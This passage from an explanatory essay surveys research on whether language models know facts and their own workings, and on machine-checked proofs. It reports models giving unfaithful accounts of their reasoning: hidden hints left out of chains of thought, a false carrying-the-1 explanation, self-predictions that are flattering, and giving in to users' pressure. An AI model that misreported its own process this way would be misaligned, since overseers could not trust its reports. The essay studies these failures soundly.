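where *x* ranges over everything else in the collection that the model doesn't reject, and *t* is the lowest probability that the probe gives to anything the model counts as believing. To estimate Pr(P given x), they ran sentences of the form "Given x, P" through the model and applied a three-way probe.

Across 12 models, the typical average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. Since one city's location rarely has any bearing on another's, a fully coherent believer should score close to 1 on cities. The probabilities were also slightly inconsistent with one another. At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs exactly satisfied the rules of the researchers' three-way version of probability, though the typical correction needed was only 1.5 percentage points for cities and 6.2 for word meanings.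 Part of this inconsistency may come from the probe.

Dies and colleagues tested whether stability affects behaviour by matching pairs of statements that had the same probability but different stability. A simulated user then challenged the model about each statement three times. The model's support for its first answer changed more for the less stable statement in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic. But the margin of error for this difference included zero in 24 of the 36, so the evidence for any single model is weak.

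Models meet the third condition, uniformity, only partly. The Llama 2 probes trained on cities also worked on translations, but in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's tests, the usual two-way probes did much worse on topics they had not been trained on. The researchers' own three-way probe carried over better. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that, in 14 small models, a single direction captured less of what a full probe could detect when the model could produce fewer of the facts. This suggests that a single direction works best on topics a model has learned thoroughly, and it may be least informative on the topics where a user most needs help.

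The condition that the model uses the state bears most directly on the claim about plausible wording, but a probe alone can't test it. A probe can detect a state that has no effect on the output, just as a hot exhaust pipe shows that a car's engine is working hard, though heating the pipe won't make the car go faster. To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes.

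In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that shifting a model's activations along their truth direction could make it treat false statements as true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a larger test on all 16 models. They took unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is located in", shifted the activations forwards or backwards along a truth direction, and measured how the probability of the correct ending changed. They also measured the change for a random ending of the same length, since a clumsy shift might disturb every word equally. The shift affected the correct ending more than the random one. The difference was 0.44 times the ordinary scatter in the measurements with the three-way probe's direction, and 0.16 times with the direction found by subtracting averages.

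These states therefore influence the output, at least in models of this size. But the correct country is also the most plausible way to finish the sentence, and a random one is usually absurd, so the comparison doesn't separate truth from plausibility. A harder test would use a common mistake, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. If moving along the direction favoured Canberra over Sydney, that would be much better evidence that the model was using truth.

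### Keeping what someone believes apart from the facts

Distinguishing true from false is harder when the text also reports what somebody thinks. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can separate what is true from what somebody believes. One task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is yes whether or not X is true.

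When a user stated a false belief, the models tended to correct it instead of confirming that the user held it. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarizes the published version of the study, which covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. Models released since May 2024 were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6 per cent less likely. When the false belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent, and the older models' by 15.5 per cent.

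Doing worse on false beliefs than on true ones is a failure, but it doesn't support the view that language models ignore the truth. A model can only show this gap if something in it distinguishes false claims from true ones. It fails because that distinction affects an answer that shouldn't depend on it.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found evidence for this explanation. They gave 10 open models 1,000 statements, half of them false, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was lower on false claims than on true ones by 28 percentage points with "I believe" and by 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims. When a user claimed to be 80 per cent confident, the five largest models were still right at least 73 per cent of the time. When the user claimed to be 100 per cent confident,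 these models' accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

In their written reasoning, the models often checked whether the claim was true without being asked to. When they did, their accuracy on false claims was only 25 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when they didn't. Nguyen and Salim then varied the instructions. For expressions like "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false claims was 48 per cent with no extra instruction, 37 per cent when the instructions required fact-checking and 81 per cent when they forbade it. So these models can usually separate a belief from a fact, but they often judge whether the claim is true instead of answering the question they were asked. The researchers didn't test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

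They also reduced the models' *attention* to the claim while the models were answering. Attention is a calculation that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 per cent, while accuracy in judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. The other nine models showed little or no clear benefit, so attention to the claim is at most part of the cause.

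Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where a model distinguishes what someone believes from what is true. They used short passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and asked either what Anna thinks or what colour the cup is. They found a small part of the activations that holds the colour. When they copied that part from a passage about a red cup into a passage about a blue one, the answer changed from blue to red. It changed just as readily whether the question was about Anna's belief or about the cup, so this part doesn't record whether the colour is the one Anna believes or the cup's real colour.

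A different part, active where the question appears, selects between Anna's belief and reality. Changing this part made the model report the other colour in the passage and did not introduce a colour from elsewhere. Steele and colleagues found the same arrangement in three families of models with about seven billion weights. They take no position on whether any of these states is a belief.

Their intervention gives the clearest evidence of any of these that a model uses an internal distinction between what is true and what someone believes. But "reality" in these passages is only what the text states, since the cup does not exist. A model that always separated Anna's opinion from the stated fact would still need some other way to check whether the text was true.

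## Whether models know what they themselves are doing

Taken literally, the claim that a computer doesn't know what it is doing is about the computer's own activity, not about external things such as cups or capital cities. A machine could know that 7 × 8 is 56 without knowing that it is multiplying.

### Anscombe's shopper

A woman making tea can say what she is doing without looking at her hands. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people always know "without observation" what they are intentionally doing. According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, she took the idea from Wittgenstein's example of knowing the position of one's own limbs. A person can tell with her eyes shut that her legs are crossed, and Anscombe extended the point to intentions.

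Thompson's (1998) encyclopedia entry *Intention* retells Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what is in the basket. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should swap the margarine for butter. The detective's knowledge comes from the basket, while the shopper's helps to determine what goes into it. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on Anscombe's argument, explains that she drew on Thomas Aquinas in calling the shopper's kind of knowledge "the cause of what it understands".

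Philosophers disagree about how people know what they are doing and whether they must know it to act on purpose. *How We Know What We're Doing* holds that people know their actions without observation, by inferring what they are doing from what they intend. *Practical Knowledge* doubts that acting on purpose strictly requires knowing what one is doing. In an example from Donald Davidson, a man presses hard on a stack of carbon paper to make ten copies. He may be making all ten on purpose without knowing whether the tenth is legible.

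A calculator has nothing like the shopper's knowledge. Its designers meant it to multiply, but nothing in its circuits represents that it is multiplying. An added routine that repeats each multiplication and flags differences is at best like the detective. A thermostat changes the room to fit its setting, as the shopper changes the basket to fit his list, but it can't answer the question "Why?" as he can, for instance by saying that he needs butter for a cake.

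A language model can answer "Why?" fluently. Researchers have therefore tried to find out whether its answers depend on what actually happened inside it.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They built an approximate copy of the model from parts called *features*, each of which tends to be active for something recognizable, such as "a number ending in 9". They mapped how the features influenced one another, then tested their findings by altering features in the original model.

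When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the sum. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produced "the sum is near 92".
- The other fixed the last digit. It combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and produced "the sum ends in 5", much as a person recalls 6 + 9 from a memorized table.

Neither path gives the answer alone, but 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, and the model answered 95.

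The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers had found no such steps in the model's computation. They had traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features involved. Their explanation is that the model learned to add as training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written.

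The evidence for the last-digit path is good because the researchers intervened on it. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared. The journal began around 1960, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The evidence that the model did *not* carry a 1 is weaker. The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured a small part of the computation, so it could have missed a carrying step. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* gives a different account of addition inside a model, which also differs from the schoolbook method. In this account, the model works out several remainders of the sum in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders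 on division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4.

The model's explanation is a valid proof that 36 + 59 is 95, and it is right that the model was adding those numbers. It is false only as an account of how the model got the answer. Anscombe didn't think that a person who adds on purpose must know what her neurons are doing. But when she adds in columns, she carries the 1 on purpose, so she knows that she is doing it. The model's explanation includes this deliberate step, which apparently never happened.

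### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

A model that writes a chain of thought (reasoning text before its answer) might do better, because its answer can depend on that text. When DeepSeek-R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter, the spelling was part of the counting. But a chain of thought can leave out something that affected the answer.

To test whether a model reports what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Anthropic researchers led by Chen did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. In their tests, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

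Models trained to write out their reasoning still describe the influence of a cue much more often than models without this training. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1, 39 and 59 per cent, come from different sets of cues, so neither is a fixed property of the model.

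Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions, asking each question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in about 29 per cent of the runs that included one. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. The problem therefore persists in newer models, though it is much smaller in some. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

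Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgment of the influence in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He takes this to suggest that models recognize the influence and suppress it. The difference may also arise because final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

Omissions also happen without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter.

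The hint test is better at revealing ignorance than knowledge. A model that copied everything in the question into its reasoning would mention every hint, even those that had no effect on its answer. To show that a model can tell what influenced it, researchers would also have to count how often it says a hint influenced it when the hint made no difference.

### Describing one's own habits

People can often describe their own habits, such as always taking the stairs. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They trained models on examples of a habit, such as choosing the riskier option, but the examples never described the habit. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, report that the models could describe the habit when asked. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds that they could not do so reliably.

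The result is still surprising, because the models couldn't have copied the description from the examples. But it needn't mean that they examined themselves. As Lederman and Mahowald note, later work found that a single direction in the activations can capture this kind of self-description. Perhaps training simply shifts the model towards everything to do with risk, including risky choices and the word "risky".

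*Looking Inward* (2024) used a stricter comparison. The researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the record didn't contain. It may have run through the hypothetical situation and reported the result.

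In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine sets of behaviour, including bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users, to test models that had no special training. Their 12 entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. To test giving in, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each academic subject, and asked the model to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates.

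| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
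| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself did not produce better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general, which suggests that models have no special knowledge of their own habits. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions fitted their own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models'. Asking about the model itself did consistently make the answers more flattering. Given only a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

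The leading models were no better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior from a description, though the margin of error does not rule out a small advantage. On some tests, models differed widely in which situations led them to misbehave, so each model had something specific to know about itself. Training a model on its own record improved its predictions about the habit the training covered but also changed that habit, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave.

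These results are compatible with Betley's. Training a model heavily on one habit may make that habit easy for it to describe. But a tendency to give in more often about law than about chemistry shows up only over many conversations, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of it.

### Detecting an inserted concept

A person usually knows that she is hungry without watching how much she eats, while others have to watch or ask. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example to explain why a test for it in models must exclude what a model could infer from its own behavior. In one earlier experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its temperature setting, which controls how randomly it picks each piece of text. But a wild sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, and a later study found that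 such surface cues explained the result.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by changing a model's activations directly, in experiments first published in 2025. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations when a user asked the model to talk about dust and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might insert a thought, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected one. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an inserted thought before writing the word and then named the concept correctly.

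Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength for the insertion. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to detect one. The insertion also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

Lindsey requires a self-report to be *grounded*, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. This is the sensitivity test applied to the model's own activity, and the model sometimes passed it in these trials. When he asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning inserted thoughts, it appeared to notice the inserted concept in only 2 of 50 trials. He leaves open whether the model is aware of anything in the way a person is.

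Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected an insertion in 54 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 32 per cent, again without false alarms. But neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. Detection was also somewhat erratic. At one setting, the insertion led Qwen to claim in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as if it had hands.

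The ability to detect inserted thoughts seems to come from a particular stage of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B, before any training as an assistant, claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had been inserted. In another model, AI2's OLMo, false alarms nearly disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The mechanisms for detecting an insertion and for naming it were largely separate. Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 11 to 64 per cent and its false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent, so training may teach models to deny having internal states that they can detect.

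Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether language models detect tampering with their activations or only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an inserted thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text did it" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish these trials from those with altered activations. The models' reports may therefore be responses to something real without being evidence that their activations were changed.

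The researchers couldn't test the Claude models this way. In a separate experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated concept into those models as they read a sentence. They could copy out the sentence correctly and also report the concept, so they had some ability to tell an inserted concept from text.

Another of his experiments comes closest to Anscombe's subject. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model answered that it was an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, it answered that it had meant to write the word, so its answer depended on its earlier activity as well as the text. This still falls short of the shopper's knowledge, because the inserted concept didn't produce the word. The model is more like someone who finds "bread" on a list in his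 pocket and concludes that he must have meant to buy it.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model could be ignorant of how it works and still be well *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that always claims 95 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.27. Someone who guesses among four options and claims 25 per cent confidence gets a better score, 0.19, despite being right far less often.

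Several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states the matching odds. Two did better than the human tester, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Larger models and those that reasoned more were generally better calibrated, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. Small models are much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights give nearly full confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

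A model's activations may contain better information than its output. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the activations that was well calibrated to whether an answer was right and another, almost unrelated, that tracked the model's stated confidence. The researchers made the stated confidence considerably more accurate by adjusting it to match the first direction. Truth probes had also detected internal distinctions that don't always appear in the output.

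Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found part of a mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. Features that favour "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer for the unknown name Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the features for known names, it named a sport for Batkin, apparently at random. They had to change the features far more than they vary naturally, so this is only part of the explanation. If the model responds to familiarity, a name that appeared often in its training data in other contexts might also lead it to guess.

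A model can be well calibrated without introspection. A person who has used a chatbot for a week can predict that it will do worse on minor poets' birthdays than on capital cities, and a model can learn the same rule. The source of the model's confidence doesn't matter for deciding when to rely on an answer, as long as the confidence matches the error rate.

### How people compare

People also misreport why they do things. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behavior using common theories about why people act, so an observer would give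 much the same explanation.

Blandfort and Pawar's models behaved similarly, describing themselves no better than they described AI agents in general. Lederman and Mahowald also see a parallel between their own results and people, who may notice that something has affected them and then make up a story about what it was. A false explanation therefore can't show that a machine lacks all self-knowledge, because by that standard people would lack it too.

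However, the shoppers were wrong only about *why* they chose a particular pair. They knew they were choosing stockings, which is the knowledge Anscombe described. A model that shares a human failing may still lack the abilities people have alongside it. When a person says she carried the 1, she usually did, because she learned the words while learning to do it, but Claude 3.5 Haiku could say it had carried the 1 without having done so.

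*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. The insertion experiments show that some self-reports depend on internal states, but success was unreliable even when the researchers chose the most favourable layer and strength. A model's stated confidence can be useful once someone has compared it with that model's error rate. There is much less support for trusting a model's account of how it reached an answer or how it would behave. A programmer who wants to know whether a model ran the tests it claims to have run should therefore check the log of commands.

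## Machine arguments whose steps can be checked

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its computation, but the explanation still proved that the sum is 95. So even if a machine can't accurately describe its own workings, it may produce an argument that a reader can use if she can check it.

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. "All metals sink in water; sodium is a metal; so sodium sinks in water" is valid but not sound, because sodium floats. Neither definition depends on who or what produced the argument, so even the calculator that printed figures at random could produce a valid proof.

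A reader who wants to rely on an argument has to find out whether each step follows and whether the premises are true. A computer can check the steps if someone has written the argument out precisely enough. A computer study of an argument for the existence of God illustrates how little this check tells us about whether the premises are true.

### Gödel's ontological argument

The logician Kurt Gödel left a short manuscript, dated 1970, with a proof that God exists. The proof uses modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Another logician, Dana Scott, wrote out a version with one small change. In 2013 the computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave both versions to theorem provers, programs that search for proofs.

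Scott's version has five axioms about "positive" properties:

1. Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
2. Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like is positive, where a God-like thing has every positive property.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

It also needs two definitions. An *essence* of a thing is a property that the thing has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has *necessary existence* if, for each of its essences, something must have that essence.

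The proof first shows that every positive property could belong to something. If nothing could have the property, it would trivially imply every property, including its own negation. By axiom 2 the negation would then be positive too, which axiom 1 rules out. So there could be a God-like being. By axiom 5 such a being would have necessary existence, and by axioms 1 and 4 being God-like would be its essence. So if there were a God-like being, there would have to be one. It is therefore possible that there must be one, and in the modal logic the proof uses, whatever is possibly necessary is true.

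The provers confirmed that the conclusion follows from Scott's axioms. They also showed that it follows in a weaker modal logic than commentators usually assumed.

Gödel's own definition of essence left out the words "that the thing has", and with this definition one of the provers, LEO-II, derived a contradiction from his axioms. Nobody seems to have noticed it in four decades. The program's output was hard to read, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo did not publish a readable account until 2016. The derivation starts from the property of being different from oneself. Nothing can have this property, so it implies every other property, and by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. If anything had necessary existence, there would have to be something different from itself, so nothing could have necessary existence. But the axioms imply that something could, because necessary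 existence is positive and, for any positive property, something could have it.

Gödel's version is still valid, because anything follows from a contradiction, but it can't be sound, because its premises can't all be true. The programs could establish this because it depends only on the logical relations among the axioms.

Scott's axioms are consistent, but consistency is much weaker than truth. If nothing could have been otherwise, we can pick any pebble and call a property positive if and only if the pebble has it. All five axioms then hold, and the God-like being is the pebble. A theorem prover treats "positive" only as the letter P, so its proof works equally well with this meaning or Gödel's.

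The example's supposition that nothing could have been otherwise follows from the axioms themselves. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel showed this for Gödel's axioms in 1987, and the provers confirmed it for Scott's. If it rained in Vienna yesterday, the axioms imply that it had to rain. Most people think it could have stayed dry. If they are right, either at least one axiom is false or something is wrong with the modal logic, because the argument is valid. The check strengthens this objection to the axioms, since nobody can blame the consequence on a faulty step. But no program can determine whether it really could have stayed dry.

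### The four-colour theorem

A person can follow every step of the ontological argument in an afternoon. It is less clear that a valid proof gives anyone knowledge when it has too many steps for anyone to follow.

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that relied on a computer.

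Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem assumes that some map needs five colours, and considers such a map with as few regions as possible. This map can't contain a region with only three neighbours. If it did, one could shrink that region to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then put the region back in a colour its neighbours don't use. This arrangement is *reducible*, meaning it can't occur in a smallest five-colour map. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand more complicated arrangements and proved by hand that every smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing that each arrangement on the list is reducible, so no map needs five colours.

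Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was not a proof in the traditional sense. He thought a proof should be convincing to mathematicians, open to formal treatment, and *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end. Nobody had gone through the reducibility calculations. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof when the arguments of Simon, a genius among them, become too long to follow. Tymoczko thought readers of Appel and Haken were doing something similar. These readers have better grounds than the Martians, because engineers understand how computers work, but those grounds come from experience. He concluded that people know the four-colour theorem partly by experiment, as they know things in physics.

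Paul Teller replied in 1980 that mathematicians survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, but that an argument can be a proof without being surveyable. This fits the definition of validity, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can survey the argument. But it doesn't explain how a reader who can't survey a proof knows that it is valid, which was Tymoczko's real question.

The history of the theorem also suggests that surveying is less secure than he assumed. Kempe's proof was short enough for anyone to survey, but it was wrong. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40 per cent of the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand and found a significant error, which they later repaired. The error was in this part of the proof, not in the computer's part, which nobody could survey.

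Tyler Burge defended reliance on computer proofs in 1998 by comparing it with reliance on memory. Someone who reaches the last line of a long proof no longer has the first line in mind. She relies on having established it, but "my memory is usually right" isn't one of her premises. If it were, every proof of more than a few lines would rest on a claim about psychology. Burge held that memory only preserves the support she already had. He extended this account to other people and then to computers. A person is entitled to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true unless she has reason to doubt it, and a computer that displays a theorem can serve as a resource for reason in the same way. Seeing the theorem on the screen gives her access to it but isn't evidence for it. On this view, her knowledge can be as independent of experience as if she had done the proof herself,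 though it is less secure.

An obvious objection to Burge is that printing intelligible sentences is no sign of being right, since a toy that answers questions with random sentences also does so. Burge can reply that anyone who knows how the toy works has a reason for doubt, which removes the entitlement. Owners of the faulty Pentium had such a reason once they read about the fault. But nearly everyone who uses a computer proof already knows a good deal about how often computers go wrong, so it is hard to say whether they are relying on a default entitlement or on that knowledge. Burge and Tymoczko agree that people can know the four-colour theorem, but they differ over what kind of knowledge it is. An externalist such as Goldman would mainly care that the method is reliable.

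In 2005 Georges Gonthier wrote a complete proof of the four-colour theorem in the formal language of the proof assistant Coq, including the part that earlier mathematicians had done by hand. He worked from a shorter proof that Neil Robertson and three colleagues had published in 1997, which used 633 arrangements. He also proved in Coq that the program which tests arrangements for reducibility gives only correct results. Readers can therefore trust Coq, which many people have used and tested on unrelated problems, instead of the single-purpose programs that Appel and Haken's readers had to trust. The calculation is still too long for readers to survey, but the statement of the theorem is short enough for them to check themselves.

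### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant such as Coq or Lean contains a small program, its *kernel*, that accepts a proof only if every step follows by one of a fixed list of rules. The rest of the software can help someone find a proof, but the proof doesn't count until the kernel has accepted it. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a program that tries steps at random, so developers can use a proof assistant to give verifiable rewards in training.

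People still have to check some things. The kernel might contain an error, or the computer might have a fault like the Pentium's. Running several kernels by different programmers on different machines makes it unlikely that a wrong proof will pass them all. The author may also have assumed something without proving it. In Lean, she can write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof to finish later, and she can add her own axioms. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, including any left by "sorry", so these assumptions are easy to check.

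Making sure that the formal statement matches what someone meant is harder. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no *positive* whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets the word "positive" when writing it in Lean, a program can refute it at once with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. This correctly refutes the Lean statement, but not Fermat's theorem. Definitions can cause similar trouble. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, defines division by zero as zero because it is convenient for division always to give a number. Lean therefore accepts a proof that 1/0 = 0. Mathematicians who use Lean know this convention, but someone who reads the statement in the ordinary way will misunderstand it.

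A kernel can't find such mistakes, because it has only the formal statement and nothing to compare it with. A person has to read the statement and any definitions it uses, and decide whether it expresses the question she had in mind. This is usually far less work than reading the proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. The company had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent.

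OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair their proofs. Reports differ about who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit did, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

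A proof assistant would have rejected a wrong sign if someone had translated that step faithfully. Valid steps would not have been enough for the two dependent manuscripts, because they started from something that the first manuscript had failed to establish. Other results in the collection also depend on one another. Leech and colleagues note that one manuscript, on whether any algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

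Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks that some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he is mainly worried about those without a Lean proof. Experts can check only a limited number. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae reports that he found only seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

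For the results that do have a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the formal statements match the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this. They were less worried about the best-known result, which concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann Hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and the manuscript claims the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, so a number theorist can check it in minutes.

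Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not be the proof in the paper. The month before, OpenAI had announced that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether equations for the flow of fluids can break down, and released a paper together with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two. They begin with a simpler case, a false proof that

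p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². That can't be right, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the proof, and a user who saw only that might have concluded that her own argument was correct.

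Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m by using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so its result is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. They conclude that the Lean proof supports the theorem but does not guarantee that the written argument is correct. OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

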